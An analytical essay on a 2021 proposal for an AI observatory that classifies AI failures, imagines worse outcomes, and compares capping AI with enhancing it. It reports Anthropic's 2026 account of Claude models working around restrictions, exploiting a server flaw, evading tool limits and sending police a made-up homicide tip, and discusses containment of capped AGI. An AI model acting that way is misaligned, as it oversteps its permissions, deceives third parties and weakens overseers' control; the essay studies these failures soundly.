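# The Transdisciplinary AI Observatory: Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy's framework for analysing AI failures

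## The proposal and the failure taxonomies behind it

An AI observatory is a standing body or project that collects and analyses information on the effects of artificial intelligence to inform policy. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2021), published in the journal *Philosophies* in January 2021, proposes how such a body should work. Analysts first collect cases in which AI systems have failed or people have misused them, and sort these cases by cause and timing. This step is called retrospective descriptive analysis. In the second step, retrospective counterfactual risk analysis, they ask how each case could plausibly have turned out worse. They then derive safety measures from both analyses. The paper ends by comparing two long-term strategies, one that limits AI to human level and one that enhances humans and AI together.

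Nadisha-Marie Aliman, then at Utrecht University, had already set out part of the programme in a 2020 doctoral thesis. Leon Kester works at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has written on AI safety since the early 2010s. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Aliman developed the main concepts, while Kester and Yampolskiy contributed critical reflections and helped with the discussion and the invented scenarios. "Transdisciplinary" refers to the mix of fields the framework draws on, chiefly cybersecurity, social psychology and human-computer interaction.

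Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy start from four of the AI observatories that existed by 2020. By their account, the Italian project studied how the public receives AI. The Czech one addressed legal, ethical and regulatory questions and tried to involve many participants. The German one had a broader scope, covering technological foresight, public administration and social debates. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran an AI Policy Observatory to help policymakers put its AI principles into practice. None of these descriptions mentions a systematic record of AI failures. For that, the three researchers turn to Yampolskiy's earlier recommendations on documenting failures and to the AI Incident Database, a catalogue that Sean McGregor described in a November 2020 paper. They also draw on Aliman's thesis, which argued that recording past failures is only reactive,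 so an observatory should add a taxonomy and some proactive security work.

### From eight cells to four

The taxonomy predates the observatory. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classified how AI systems become dangerous, using a grid of two stages by four causes. The letters are Yampolskiy's, and the words after each letter summarise the paper's explanation.

| Stage | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
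|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | a: harmful by design | c: errors in design | e: a complete system from an unknown source | g: self-improvement on the way to advanced abilities |
| After deployment | b: hacked or misused later | d: faults that show up in use | f: hardware accidents | h: self-improvement beyond human level |

The examples range from the ordinary to the far-fetched. A programmer, or a janitor with access, might sabotage a system during development (a). A hacker might flip a single sign in the objective of a system meant to cure cancer, so that it tries to maximise the number of cases (b). Developers might leave a bug in the code or give the system goals that clash with human values (c). A user might issue a badly thought-out command, or a speech recogniser might transcribe "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach" (d). An AI might be decoded from an extraterrestrial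 signal (e), or a cosmic ray might flip the one bit on which a system's friendliness depends (f).

Yampolskiy uses "internal causes", the name of the last column, narrowly to mean self-modifications that originate in the system itself, and has in mind an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself into a more capable one. He concedes that the line between before and after deployment is very blurry for such a system, and suggests drawing it at the point where the system passes human ability instead. The column also includes a much more mundane case, IBM's Watson, which had picked up a habit of swearing from bad data. Yampolskiy files this under h as a mild form of antisocial behaviour.

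Yampolskiy used the grid to argue that deliberately malevolent design was the most important problem, while most safety researchers worried about systems that become dangerous through poor design. He reasoned that a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault as well. The sceptics' usual reply, that the imagined dangers are side effects that may never appear once a system is built, also doesn't apply to a system designed to do harm. These are good reasons to keep malice in the grid, but they give little indication of how often malice is the cause in practice, and Yampolskiy offers no count. He also admits that most of the problems would fit several cells, and that he placed each one where it seemed most likely to occur.

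*Error-Correction for AI Safety* (Aliman, Elands et al., 2020), whose eight authors include Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, reworked the grid. It divides all systems into Type I, which cannot consciously create and understand explanatory knowledge, and Type II, which can. Present-day AI is Type I, and humans are the only known Type II systems. For Type I, the paper keeps the three columns of external causes, which gives six risks, Ia to If. It reserves internal causes for Type II and splits the old column into harm the system does on purpose and harm it does by mistake, on the ground that a being with intentions can do either, as a human can.

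Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy therefore stopped using "independently" for any existing AI system. This is partly a matter of definition, since they describe Type II systems as the ones that can act independently and intentionally. They also have a psychological reason. They cite moral psychology research which found that the more harm people associate with a machine, the more intention they read into it. After a serious accident with no obvious culprit, people might blame the machine. The researchers want to prevent this and keep human causes and responsibility in view. Even if a Type I system seems to turn treacherous after its release, they classify this as bad design, risk Ic.

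The new cells leave out part of what Yampolskiy's column covered, though. That column was about a mechanism, self-modification, and a program can rewrite itself without being conscious. Aliman, Elands and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, saying that their new cells need not match the old g and h because the original taxonomy never required their definition of a Type II system. They do not address where an unconscious system that modifies itself should now go, but by elimination it has to count as somebody's mistake.

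In the observatory paper, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy narrowed the taxonomy a second time. They left out Type II systems and the environment column because they wanted only classes of risk that matter in practice and have already occurred. (A preprint of the paper, *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020), mistakenly calls present-day AI Type II; the journal version has Type I.) Four cells remain, and the examples given here are from the paper.

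| Stage | On purpose | By mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Ia: a fraudster uses a cloned voice of a chief executive to obtain about $243,000 | Ic: face recognition misidentifies people whom its training data underrepresent |
| After deployment | Ib: researchers find ways to fool autonomous vehicles | Id: face recognition fails because people wear masks in a pandemic |

This simplification is sensible for a body that records past events. An observatory will have no cases of alien AI to record, and it can file a bit flip under Id, since Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy describe the right-hand column as covering unintentional "failures and events". The loss of the fourth column is harder to judge, because systems that choose their own steps towards a goal were rare in 2020 and are now common.

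### Scott and Yampolskiy's codes, and the case of Tay

Alongside the grid, Yampolskiy collected actual failures. A timeline of them circulated as a preprint from October 2016, and *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* followed in the journal *Foresight* in 2019. The observatory paper cites the *Foresight* article as a precedent for documenting failures. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes the timeline as several dozen cases that rise exponentially in frequency and severity. That trend deserves some caution because more companies were releasing AI products in those years and more journalists were writing about them, so a list of reported failures would have grown even if the products had become no worse. Yampolskiy's rule for predicting failures depends less on the trend: "An AI designed to do X will eventually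 fail to do X." By this rule, a system built to screen job applicants will eventually screen them badly.

Peter Scott and Yampolskiy then developed a more detailed classification than the grid. They describe each failure on four dimensions and attach a short code for each.

| Dimension | Codes |
|---|---|
| Consequences: who bears them, and of what kind | Individuals: CIP physical, CIM mental, CIE emotional, CIF financial. Corporations: CCF financial, CCC cultural. Communities: CYF financial, CYS social, CYC cultural |
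| Agency: how far people intended the failure | AA accidental, AN negligent, AI intentional, AM malicious |
| Preventability | PT trivial, PS with some difficulty, PD with great difficulty, PU unpreventable |
| Lifecycle stage at which the failure entered | LC concept, LD design, LE development, LT testing, LO operation, LG decommissioning |

Under agency, a failure is accidental if nobody foresaw it or could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have. "Intentional" covers deliberate acts without malice, such as displaying Uber customers' names and locations on a screen at a launch party. A failure can have several codes of the same kind. For example, Scott and Yampolskiy assign the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to the design, development and operation stages of the lifecycle.

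Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy use none of this to classify their cases. They come closest when they remark that an observatory could add a numerical rating of intensity, such as the intensity of harm, to the four cells. Their table leaves out preventability and puts negligence and blameless accidents in the same column, and a well-known case shows why this is a problem.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations with Twitter users. Within hours it was posting racist messages. Scott and Yampolskiy classify the episode as an accident (AA) that had social consequences for a community (CYS), that Microsoft could have prevented with some difficulty (PS), and that originated in the chatbot's concept or design (LC/LD).

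The second code is open to dispute. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the outcome, it is odd to say that Microsoft could have prevented it with only some difficulty. Scott and Yampolskiy treat agency and preventability as independent, so the two codes do not formally clash. But the year before Tay's release, Yampolskiy had written about Watson's swearing and about systems that learn from bad examples. AN, for negligent, looks at least as defensible as AA. Scott and Yampolskiy warn that judgements of agency and preventability are partly subjective.

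Of the four cells, only Ia is clearly wrong for Tay. Microsoft decided before the launch to let strangers teach the bot, which makes Tay a design mistake (Ic), in line with the LC/LD of the longer code. But the racist messages came only after release, from an interaction the designers had not expected, and the observatory paper describes Id as the class for unanticipated uses and contexts after deployment. There is also a case for Ib, because some users set out to provoke Tay. Yampolskiy's original cell b includes people who deliberately feed a system false information, and the 2021 examples of Ib include the poisoning of AI systems after deployment. In the 2015 grid, Tay would probably have gone in cell h with Watson, but that cell no longer exists.

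Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy concede part of this. They say that Ic can be hard to tell from Id when several influences combine, and in a few cases even from Ia, when people hold different ethical views of what the designers were doing. They propose publishing the sources so that outsiders can correct a placement. That helps with errors, but it helps less with Tay, where everyone can agree on the facts and still disagree on the cell. The choice of cell also has practical consequences. An observatory that files Tay under Ib will recommend defences against abusive users. Under Ic it will recommend that companies not launch such a product without filters, and under Id that they watch it closely after launch. Microsoft needed all three measures, but the scheme as they present it does not provide for more than one cell per event.

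### A test case from October 2026

People still had a part in every step of Tay's failure, either by designing it or by provoking it. Newer cases are harder to fit into a table that has only human causes. On October 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on things its Claude models had done on real websites and systems without anyone intending them to. Anthropic groups them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

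The best-documented case is a false tip to the police. On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached an investigator. The police learned of it from Anthropic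 in October.

Nobody built Claude to mislead the police and nobody had hacked it, which rules out Ia and Ib. There is evidence for each of the other two categories. Anthropic traces most of the behaviours in its report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot finish a task as given, and the company is changing its training in response. That suggests a flaw from before deployment, Ic, as does the 2020 rule about systems that only seem treacherous. But the gap in the instructions for the Philadelphia run fits Yampolskiy's cell d, where he put poorly thought-through commands. Anthropic accepts some of this, if the summary of its report on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), is correct. The company reportedly says that clearer wording of the tasks might have avoided some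 of the failures, but also that vague tasks come up every day in ordinary use.

The timing is also hard to classify. Haiku 4.5 was already a public product, but this was an internal test on the live internet, so it is unclear whether it counts as before or after deployment. Scott and Yampolskiy's taxonomy at least has a code for testing.

Such cases do not fit the missing "independently" column as Yampolskiy defines it, because Claude did not modify itself in any of the four kinds of incident, as far as Anthropic's description goes. It chose an action that nobody had asked for, and none of the taxonomies has a category for that. The test in the 2015 grid is whether the system modified itself, the test in the 2020 revision is whether it is conscious, and Scott and Yampolskiy's agency codes cover only what humans intended.

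Either cell would group the police tip with very different failures. Id also includes a face recogniser defeated by masks, and Ic includes a skewed set of training photographs. In those cases the system does its one job badly, whereas in most of Anthropic's cases the system met an obstacle and found a way round it. A regulator would want to know this, because such a system may also find a way round the next obstacle, including one put there for safety. The label "by mistake" accurately describes the people involved but omits what the system did.

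Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy could fairly reply that a column headed "independently" might have helped a company avoid responsibility. The Philadelphia police addressed their complaint to technology companies, which "must take all appropriate steps necessary" to keep false information from law enforcement. But an observatory can record that a system worked around a restriction without calling the system conscious or excusing its maker. The four cells need not hold that information themselves, because the framework also groups similar events into clusters within each cell. Persistence could be one of these clusters, so much depends on how analysts form them.

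## Analysing past failures and how they could have been worse

To show how an observatory might form its clusters, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy built their own sample record. They searched the web for articles from 2018 to 2020, using terms such as "neural network" and "deepfakes", and "AI" combined with "bias", "failure" or "attack". They also used very general terms to look for events outside their four classes of risk, but found none. Then they grouped similar events within each class, which gave 15 clusters. The last column of the table shows which clusters they kept for the second analysis, in which they imagined worse outcomes.

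| Class | Cluster | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ia: on purpose, before deployment | Crime by impersonation, for example with cloned voices | No |
| Ia | Defamation, harassment, revenge and sexual extortion | Yes |
| Ia | Misinformation and disinformation | Yes |
| Ia | Non-consensual voyeurism | Yes |
| Ia | Espionage, intelligence gathering and profiling | No |
| Ia | Research that demonstrates malicious AI | Yes |
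| Ia | Automated disconcertion | Yes |
| Ib: on purpose, after deployment | Research on weaknesses in deployed systems | Yes |
| Ic: by mistake, before deployment | Algorithmic bias, including misidentified faces and inaccurate AI-aided diagnosis | No |
| Ic | Systems that performed badly and that their owners halted | No |
| Ic | Law enforcement tools that threaten privacy | No |
| Ic | Systems built on pseudoscience, such as spotting criminals by their faces | No |
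| Ic | Persuasive and targeted methods that distort users' judgement | No |
| Ic | Automated peer pressure | Yes |
| Id: by mistake, after deployment | Unforeseen uses and conditions | Yes |

The only cluster under Ib consists almost entirely of work by security researchers, who fooled medical AI, email protection and autonomous vehicles so that developers could fix the weaknesses before criminals found them. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy point out that attackers may already be exploiting undisclosed flaws. A search of published articles would miss those.

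Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy use "automated disconcertion" to mean the doubt that deepfakes create merely by existing. People may dismiss a real recording as fake, accept a fake as real, or be unable to decide in a reasonable time. In Gabon, a false belief spread that an official video of the president was a deepfake, which contributed to a failed military coup. They call the pattern "automated" because, once started, it recurs without anyone's further involvement. They class it under Ia because people designed the deepfake tools on purpose, although someone who mislabels a video may be making an honest mistake.

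Automated peer pressure is a similar side effect, also classified as Ic. Companies designed social media for ordinary commercial reasons, but its users now feel a social pressure that no person directly and consciously exerts. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy see this pressure as one of several factors behind the spread of propaganda and the harm to young users' mental health. The concept is harder to define because ordinary peer pressure is often unintended too, and they give no single event comparable to the one in Gabon.

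### Learning from disasters that nearly happened

The second analysis takes its main idea from the study of natural disasters. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, Woo (2019) argued that risk analysts should study downward counterfactuals, which are ways a past event could have gone worse. Upward counterfactuals are ways it could have gone better. The analyst starts from a real event, imagines a change that raises the loss, perhaps by 10%, and keeps adding changes that raise it further until nobody can think of another plausible one. People differ in how well they imagine disasters, so Woo prefers to work in a group, with people taking turns to suggest how things could have become worse.

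The earthquake that killed about 9,000 people in Nepal in April 2015 struck around noon on a Saturday, when the schools were empty. It wrecked about 26,000 classrooms. On a school day, one death per wrecked classroom would have added more than 25,000 to the toll. Woo also considers an 1833 earthquake off Sumatra, whose tsunami mostly dissipated in the open ocean. A 1999 study of coral growth suggested that the earthquake's magnitude might have been as high as 9.2. If the same fault had broken about 1,000 km further northwest, the tsunami would have hit Sri Lanka and southeast India, as one did in December 2004. Three months before that disaster, American seismologists published a hazard model that allowed for a magnitude 9.2 earthquake in the region, but it covered only ground shaking.

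Woo picked these examples with hindsight. An analyst in 1999 would have had many other bad outcomes to consider, and Woo accepts that the possible combinations run into the thousands, so the search should concentrate on the most plausible ones. Seismologists can judge plausibility from their knowledge of faults and tides, but people who study AI failures have much less knowledge to draw on.

Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy draw on Roese and Epstude (2017), *The functional theory of counterfactual thinking*, for the psychology of their method. The theory holds that thoughts about what might have been are useful because they help people prepare to pursue their goals and regulate their feelings. The three researchers stress the preparation. A problem makes someone think about how things could have gone, and the thought leads to an action that corrects the error. They want observatories to set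 up the same kind of loop for a whole society.

The theory supports them less directly than they suggest, because psychologists connect preparation mainly with upward counterfactuals. According to *Dispositional optimism weakly predicts upward, rather than downward, counterfactual thinking*, imagining a better outcome can show people how to improve, whereas downward counterfactuals, which involve imagining a worse one, have more to do with managing emotions. *The Efficacy of Downward Counterfactual Thinking for Regulating Emotional Memories* attributes a similar division to the theory's original version. For example, someone who survives a car crash and reflects that it could have been fatal may simply feel relieved.

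Relief is only one possible reaction. In the 2017 version of the theory, a counterfactual can also change behaviour through emotion and motivation, whatever its content, and Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy hope that thinking about deaths will make people more cautious. Once they have a lethal scenario, they also suggest using upward counterfactuals to ask how someone could have kept the harm below the lethal level. This question leads more directly to practical advice.

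### From 15 clusters to eight

The procedure has four operations.

1. **Classify.** Analysts assign each recorded event to one of the four classes, or to a spare class for unknown patterns.
2. **Cluster.** They group similar events within each class.
3. **Prune.** They go through every event and try, within a time limit they set themselves, to think of a plausible worse version that reaches a harm threshold. They discard the event if they fail.
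4. **Assemble.** They put the remaining events back into their clusters. Any cluster with at least one event left goes on to the next stage.

To prune the events, analysts rate the harm *h* in the imagined worse version of each one on a scale from 1 to 5: almost no harm (1), minor harm (2), major harm (3), lethal harm (4) and existential risk (5). They keep an event when *h* ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. The paper sets τ = 4, so they keep only events whose worse version involves lethal harm or existential risk.

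In a worse version of Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, an investigator believes the tip, officers pursue an innocent person and that person dies. An analyst who finds this chain plausible rates it 4 and keeps the event, but a colleague who doubts that the police would act on one vague tip discards it.

Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy found a lethal version for only a few "rare samples" and deleted a large number of events. More than half of the clusters still remained, because a cluster is kept if at least one of its events is.

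### From a pandemic to a response team

For each remaining cluster, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy wrote a design fiction, a short invented scenario for thinking through a technology's effects. These are set in an alternative past, whereas design fictions are usually set in the future. The scenarios about deliberate harm specify an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Examples include suicides and violent deaths among victims of fabricated material, political killings set off by disinformation, and attacks on vehicles or medical systems. The scenarios about mistakes describe what the AI's designers wanted, what they could not have known and what went wrong.

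The cluster on unforeseen conditions illustrates each step from recorded failures to advice. Its recorded events include the face recognition that failed on masked faces, medical AI whose biases emerged only in new places, and a content filter that mistook a historical photograph of Aboriginal men in chains for nudity. COVID-19 caused problems for many AI systems because their training data predated the pandemic and data about the new disease were scarce. In the design fiction, a more aggressive pathogen appears and people have to react faster. They rely on medical AI, but its recommendations become unreliable because its old data no longer apply and its new data are too scarce and biased.

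Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy describe the result only as a potential "major risk". Major harm is a 3 on their scale, below the threshold. They probably meant something worse, since they say they consider only scenarios at or above that threshold, but they never explain how the failure would kill anyone.

They conclude from the actual failures that developers should test more, keep updating their systems and deploy them in stages, much as regulators approve vaccines in phases. They also recommend that organisations in every safety-critical field plan for a team of people who can respond when an operator notices errors spreading, however well the AI performs now. They add, based on the imagined pathogen, that organisations should form these teams early, including in medicine, financial markets, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

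The design fiction contributed little to this sensible advice, because the real failures had already led Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy to staged deployment and response teams. It contributed more elsewhere. After looking at real cases of fake sexual images, they recommended legal protection, hotlines and shelters for victims. Imagining a victim's suicide made them consider how little time there is to help, and they proposed software that detects a wave of harassment and alerts a human operator, who can ask social services to contact the victim. The scenarios about attacks on vehicles led them to propose compulsory security updates and systems that compare readings from several types of sensor.

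Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy gave no guidelines of their own for the five clusters of ordinary design failures under Ic, and referred readers to a survey of existing AI ethics guidelines. These clusters include algorithmic bias, which has already harmed people.

### Two separate groups

According to the paper, one group should prune the events and a different group should write the design fictions. The first group goes through the events one at a time and saves each lethal version it finds. The second group receives only the names of the surviving clusters and invents as many scenarios as it can for each. It then compares its scenarios with the saved ones and adds any it missed.

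Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy worry that writers who know the original events, or the first group's ideas about them, will produce slight variations on these, whereas a writer who knows only the heading "unforeseen uses and conditions" has more freedom. They also think the two jobs suit different people, because pruning requires following one detailed case to one worse outcome, while writing requires getting many different stories out of a general heading.

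Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy say they kept the groups separate in their own example. With three authors, the groups must have been tiny unless other people took part. The paper doesn't report how many scenarios each group produced or how much the scenarios overlapped, so it is unclear whether separating the groups led to more variety. The separation doesn't provide a check on the pruning, because the second group never sees the clusters the first group dropped.

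### Problems with the pruning

Such a check would have been useful. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy do not state how many events they collected, how many each cluster contained or how many they kept. They also give no measure of agreement between raters. Another team could follow the same procedure, get different clusters and be unable to find out why.

At least one of their decisions looks wrong. They dropped the cluster on algorithmic bias, which includes inaccurate AI-aided diagnosis, although a patient can die if a system misses a serious illness. Yet they kept other cases of biased medical AI in the cluster on unforeseen conditions. Perhaps they found no lethal version because their source was a study of unbalanced training data, with no injured patient. But they kept both research clusters, which also consist largely of demonstrations.

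Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy created a lethal version of the research clusters by changing people's motives, which they consider permissible in a downward counterfactual. They imagined that security researchers who had wanted to expose weaknesses wanted to do harm instead. Most of Woo's changes are smaller, such as an earthquake on a different day or further along the same fault. If analysts may also imagine well-meaning people as murderers, they can find a lethal version of almost any security research, and deliberate harm will survive the pruning more easily than mistakes.

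Counting the clusters therefore gives a distorted picture of how common malice is. Eight of the original 15 fall under deliberate causes, as do six of the eight that remained. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, counted incidents instead and found some degree of malicious intent in eight of the 92 then in the AI Incident Database, or just under 9%. In three of these, people manipulated AI into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Two involved hacking, and one a fake video of a public official. The other two are doubtful because the supposed culprit was software: a video game opponent that exploited a bug, and Wikipedia bots that made competing edits.

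These figures don't contradict each other, because a cluster can hold one event or hundreds. If the three researchers had put all deepfake abuse into one cluster, the share of deliberate clusters would have fallen even though the events were the same. Their search terms also mattered, since "deepfakes" and "attack" mostly turn up deliberate harm. The database has gaps too. For example, it may not include the harassment of a private person with fake images. Williams and Yampolskiy make their conclusion conditional on its incidents being representative. The database is still the better guide to frequency, and it gives little support to Yampolskiy's 2015 view that malevolent design was the most important problem, unless the rare malicious cases do far more damage than the others.

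Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy anticipate some of these objections. They call the scale and the threshold purely illustrative and expect real observatories to need better ones. They also accept that ratings of harm depend on the rater. They chose a high threshold partly for this reason, because people should argue less about a death than about whether a lesser harm is minor or major. They insist that neither analysis can predict the future, since nobody knows what people will discover or invent later.

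This is a reasonable defence for a demonstration, though the missing numbers would matter much more in an observatory's published findings. The high threshold also removes less disagreement than they hope. Two raters can agree that a death counts as 4 and still disagree about whether a death was plausible, as in the Philadelphia example. An observatory could have two analysts prune the same events separately, then publish how often they agree and their reasons for each event they drop.

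### Adding probabilities

The harm threshold also doesn't account for how likely the worse version was, requiring only that it be plausible. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, suggest a way to estimate this likelihood. One team writes detailed stories about AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters separately estimate how often each event would occur and how much it would cost. In the simplest case, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ, where λ is the number of such events per year and ξ is the average loss from each. The observatory's *h* corresponds roughly to ξ, but the threshold has no equivalent of λ, so it can't distinguish a lethal accident that might happen every month from one that might happen once in a thousand years.

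Both proposals separate two groups of people, but for different reasons. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy want a greater variety of stories, while Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to be free to doubt a frightening story and give it a low probability. Carpenter and colleagues' 2025 proposal also doesn't have to start from a past event. They warn against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than what has already happened. Downward counterfactuals help counter this habit, but analysts who start from recorded failures may still overlook a catastrophe that resembles none of them.

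Carpenter and colleagues concede that nobody can check an imagined loss against a real one. They first assume that errors in these estimates average out to zero, and they treat overanxious underwriters separately. A record of actual AI failures and the harm each one caused would at least give underwriters some known losses for comparison.

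## Limiting AI or enhancing it as long-term safety strategies

Staged deployment and response teams deal with existing AI systems. For much more capable systems, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy compare two long-term strategies, artificial stupidity (AS) and eternal creativity (EC). They describe three fundamental differences between the two, which they call "contradistinctions". Yampolskiy had developed AS with Michaël Trazzi, then at Sorbonne University. EC comes from Aliman's 2020 thesis and from papers Aliman wrote with Kester and others, including one with Yampolskiy. The two strategies lead to much the same near-term advice, and the paper doesn't choose between them.

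### Artificial stupidity

The name "artificial stupidity" comes from a trick for making machines seem human. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a computer imitates a person in written conversation, and pointed out that the computer could hide its skill at arithmetic by making deliberate mistakes. Video game designers still make computer opponents miss their first shot so that players have a chance. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose a similar handicap as a safety measure. They would build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, but limit it to the level of an average human or below.

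Trazzi and Yampolskiy worry that AI tends not to stay at human level for long. In the game of Go, it went from strong amateur to superhuman within months. A system that did this in virtually every field would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a superintelligence, and people could lose control of it. The two therefore estimate what the human brain can do and suggest limits on AI hardware.

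| Resource | Estimate for humans | Suggested limit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits | About 10⁷ bits; more than 10 Gb is unsafe | An AGI might store knowledge more compactly than a brain |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three pointers to stored items | Computers and brains retrieve information in different ways |
| Processing | Up to 100 milliseconds for a complex image | Artificial delays | The right delay depends on the content |
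| Clock speed | Neurons peak at about 200 Hz | No figure | Brains do far more in parallel, so a computer this slow might not work in real time |
| Operations | At most about 10¹⁷ per second | No figure | Better algorithms could achieve more with fewer operations |

For decisions, they suggest copying Hick's law, a finding from psychology that people take longer to choose when they face more uncertainty. The decision time is *T* = *a* + *bH*, where *a* and *b* are constants and *H* is the entropy of the options, a measure of uncertainty. With *n* equally likely options, *H* = log₂ *n*, so going from four options to eight adds the same delay as going from two to four.

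These limits mainly prevent an AI from thinking too fast. Bostrom also describes superintelligence made up of many smaller minds working together, and none of the limits restricts how many capped systems someone can run at once. The storage limit rules out today's large language models, whose parameters alone can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a developer who followed it would have to invent a different kind of AI.

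The software measures are meant to keep the system from escaping its hardware limits. Designers would forbid it to rewrite its own code, or encrypt the code to make this harder. Trazzi and Yampolskiy think the system could not talk a human into changing the code either, because an AI of human intelligence would lack superhuman powers of manipulation. But human fraudsters manipulate people without such powers.

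They also propose building in human biases. An AI with the planning fallacy, the tendency to plan too optimistically, would fail to plan a takeover. A bias towards the status quo would make it prefer inaction. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people were watching, so it would behave the same when nobody was. Some of these biases could just as easily do harm. Conservatism, for example, is supposed to make the AI keep its initial values, which helps only if the designers got those values right. The spotlight effect is also hard to reconcile with their suggestion to prevent the AI from knowing that anyone is observing it.

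Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that they assume the first AGI will use neural networks to emulate the brain. They also concede that a ban on self-improvement may be incompatible with letting people correct the system, that an AI under such heavy constraints may not be generally intelligent, and that the design offers no route to a safe superintelligence. They argue that fully specifying the limits of human thought is at least as hard as passing the Turing test, since anyone with such a specification could predict how a person would answer. Designers therefore have to use rough maximums. In *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), a shorter version for the journal *Patterns*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy kept the hardware limits, dropped the sections on biases and self-improvement, and asked data scientists to collect standardised measurements of human abilities.

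### Eternal creativity

EC draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that humans' only uniquely significant trait is their ability to create new explanations. People who understand how germs cause disease, for instance, can invent vaccines and sterile surgery. Deutsch holds that only the laws of nature limit what such knowledge can achieve. The strategy therefore classifies systems as Type II if they can consciously create and understand explanations, and as Type I if they can't.

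In *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, the source of the observatory's risk classes, Aliman and colleagues describe this ability as asking what could happen, what could have happened and why, including "what I could have done". They say that a superintelligence could be Type I and that a Type II system need not be especially clever, so intelligence does not separate the two types. Consciousness alone does not separate them either, because *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* puts conscious non-human mammals in Type I.

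EC also relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that no society can predict its own future knowledge. If people could say today exactly what someone will discover in ten years, they would already have discovered it. So nobody can design a safety system that anticipates every future threat. Aliman concludes that "the price of security is eternal creativity", meaning that people must never stop correcting errors and inventing solutions. To do this well, they should enhance human and AI creativity together.

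The practical proposals are thin. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy suggest that active inference, a theory in which a system acts partly to reduce its own uncertainty, could make Type I AI better at exploring. For humans, their most concrete example is their own method of having people with different mental strengths prune events and write scenarios. That may improve a workshop, but keeping humans level with a superintelligence would take far more.

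Aliman and colleagues also formulated the "AI safety paradox", the idea that control and value alignment are "conjugate requirements". They use "conjugate" figuratively, borrowing it from physics, where it describes pairs of quantities such as position and momentum. The more precisely one is known, the less precisely the other can be. People can control a Type I system comparatively easily, but it does not understand human morality well enough to share human values in every domain. A Type II system could understand those values and might even develop new ones with humans, but people could neither predict nor control what it did.

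This conjecture about two kinds of system is unproven, and it assumes that a system needs conscious understanding to act reliably on human values. The claim about control is also weaker in practice than it sounds, since Claude, which counts as Type I by their definition, worked around its restrictions in incidents that Anthropic reported in October 2026.

### Three differences and their consequences for rights

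*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* compares the strategies on three points.

| Point of comparison | Artificial stupidity | Eternal creativity |
|---|---|---|
| What regulation should distinguish | Levels of intelligence or performance: up to human level, or superintelligent | Type I from Type II |
| What regulation should do | Restrict AI's abilities | Enhance human and artificial abilities |
| How to treat hardware | Match it to the limits of the human brain | Ignore what a system consists of and combine useful functions |

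The first difference matters most, because EC ties both control and rights to a system's type.

| System | Known examples | Can people control it? | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, not conscious | All present-day AI | Yes | None proposed |
| Type I, conscious | Non-human mammals; no AI | Yes | Similar to animal rights |
| Type II | Humans; no AI | No | Equal to human rights |

Under EC, it would be wrong to enslave a Type II AI, however useful it was. EC and AS therefore conflict over more than regulation. An AI with the general intelligence of an average person might well be Type II. If so, its designers would, under AS, be restricting a person's memory and implanting biases to keep that person obedient. Trazzi and Yampolskiy measure only ability, so their framework gives them no reason to check whether an AI is Type II.

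### Whether a cap could hold

Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy give two reasons from the EC standpoint against banning Type II AI. Society might lose a useful variety of ways to solve problems, and malicious actors could build such systems anyway. AS limits AI instead of banning it, but the second objection still applies because anyone who wants a more powerful AI can leave out the limits.

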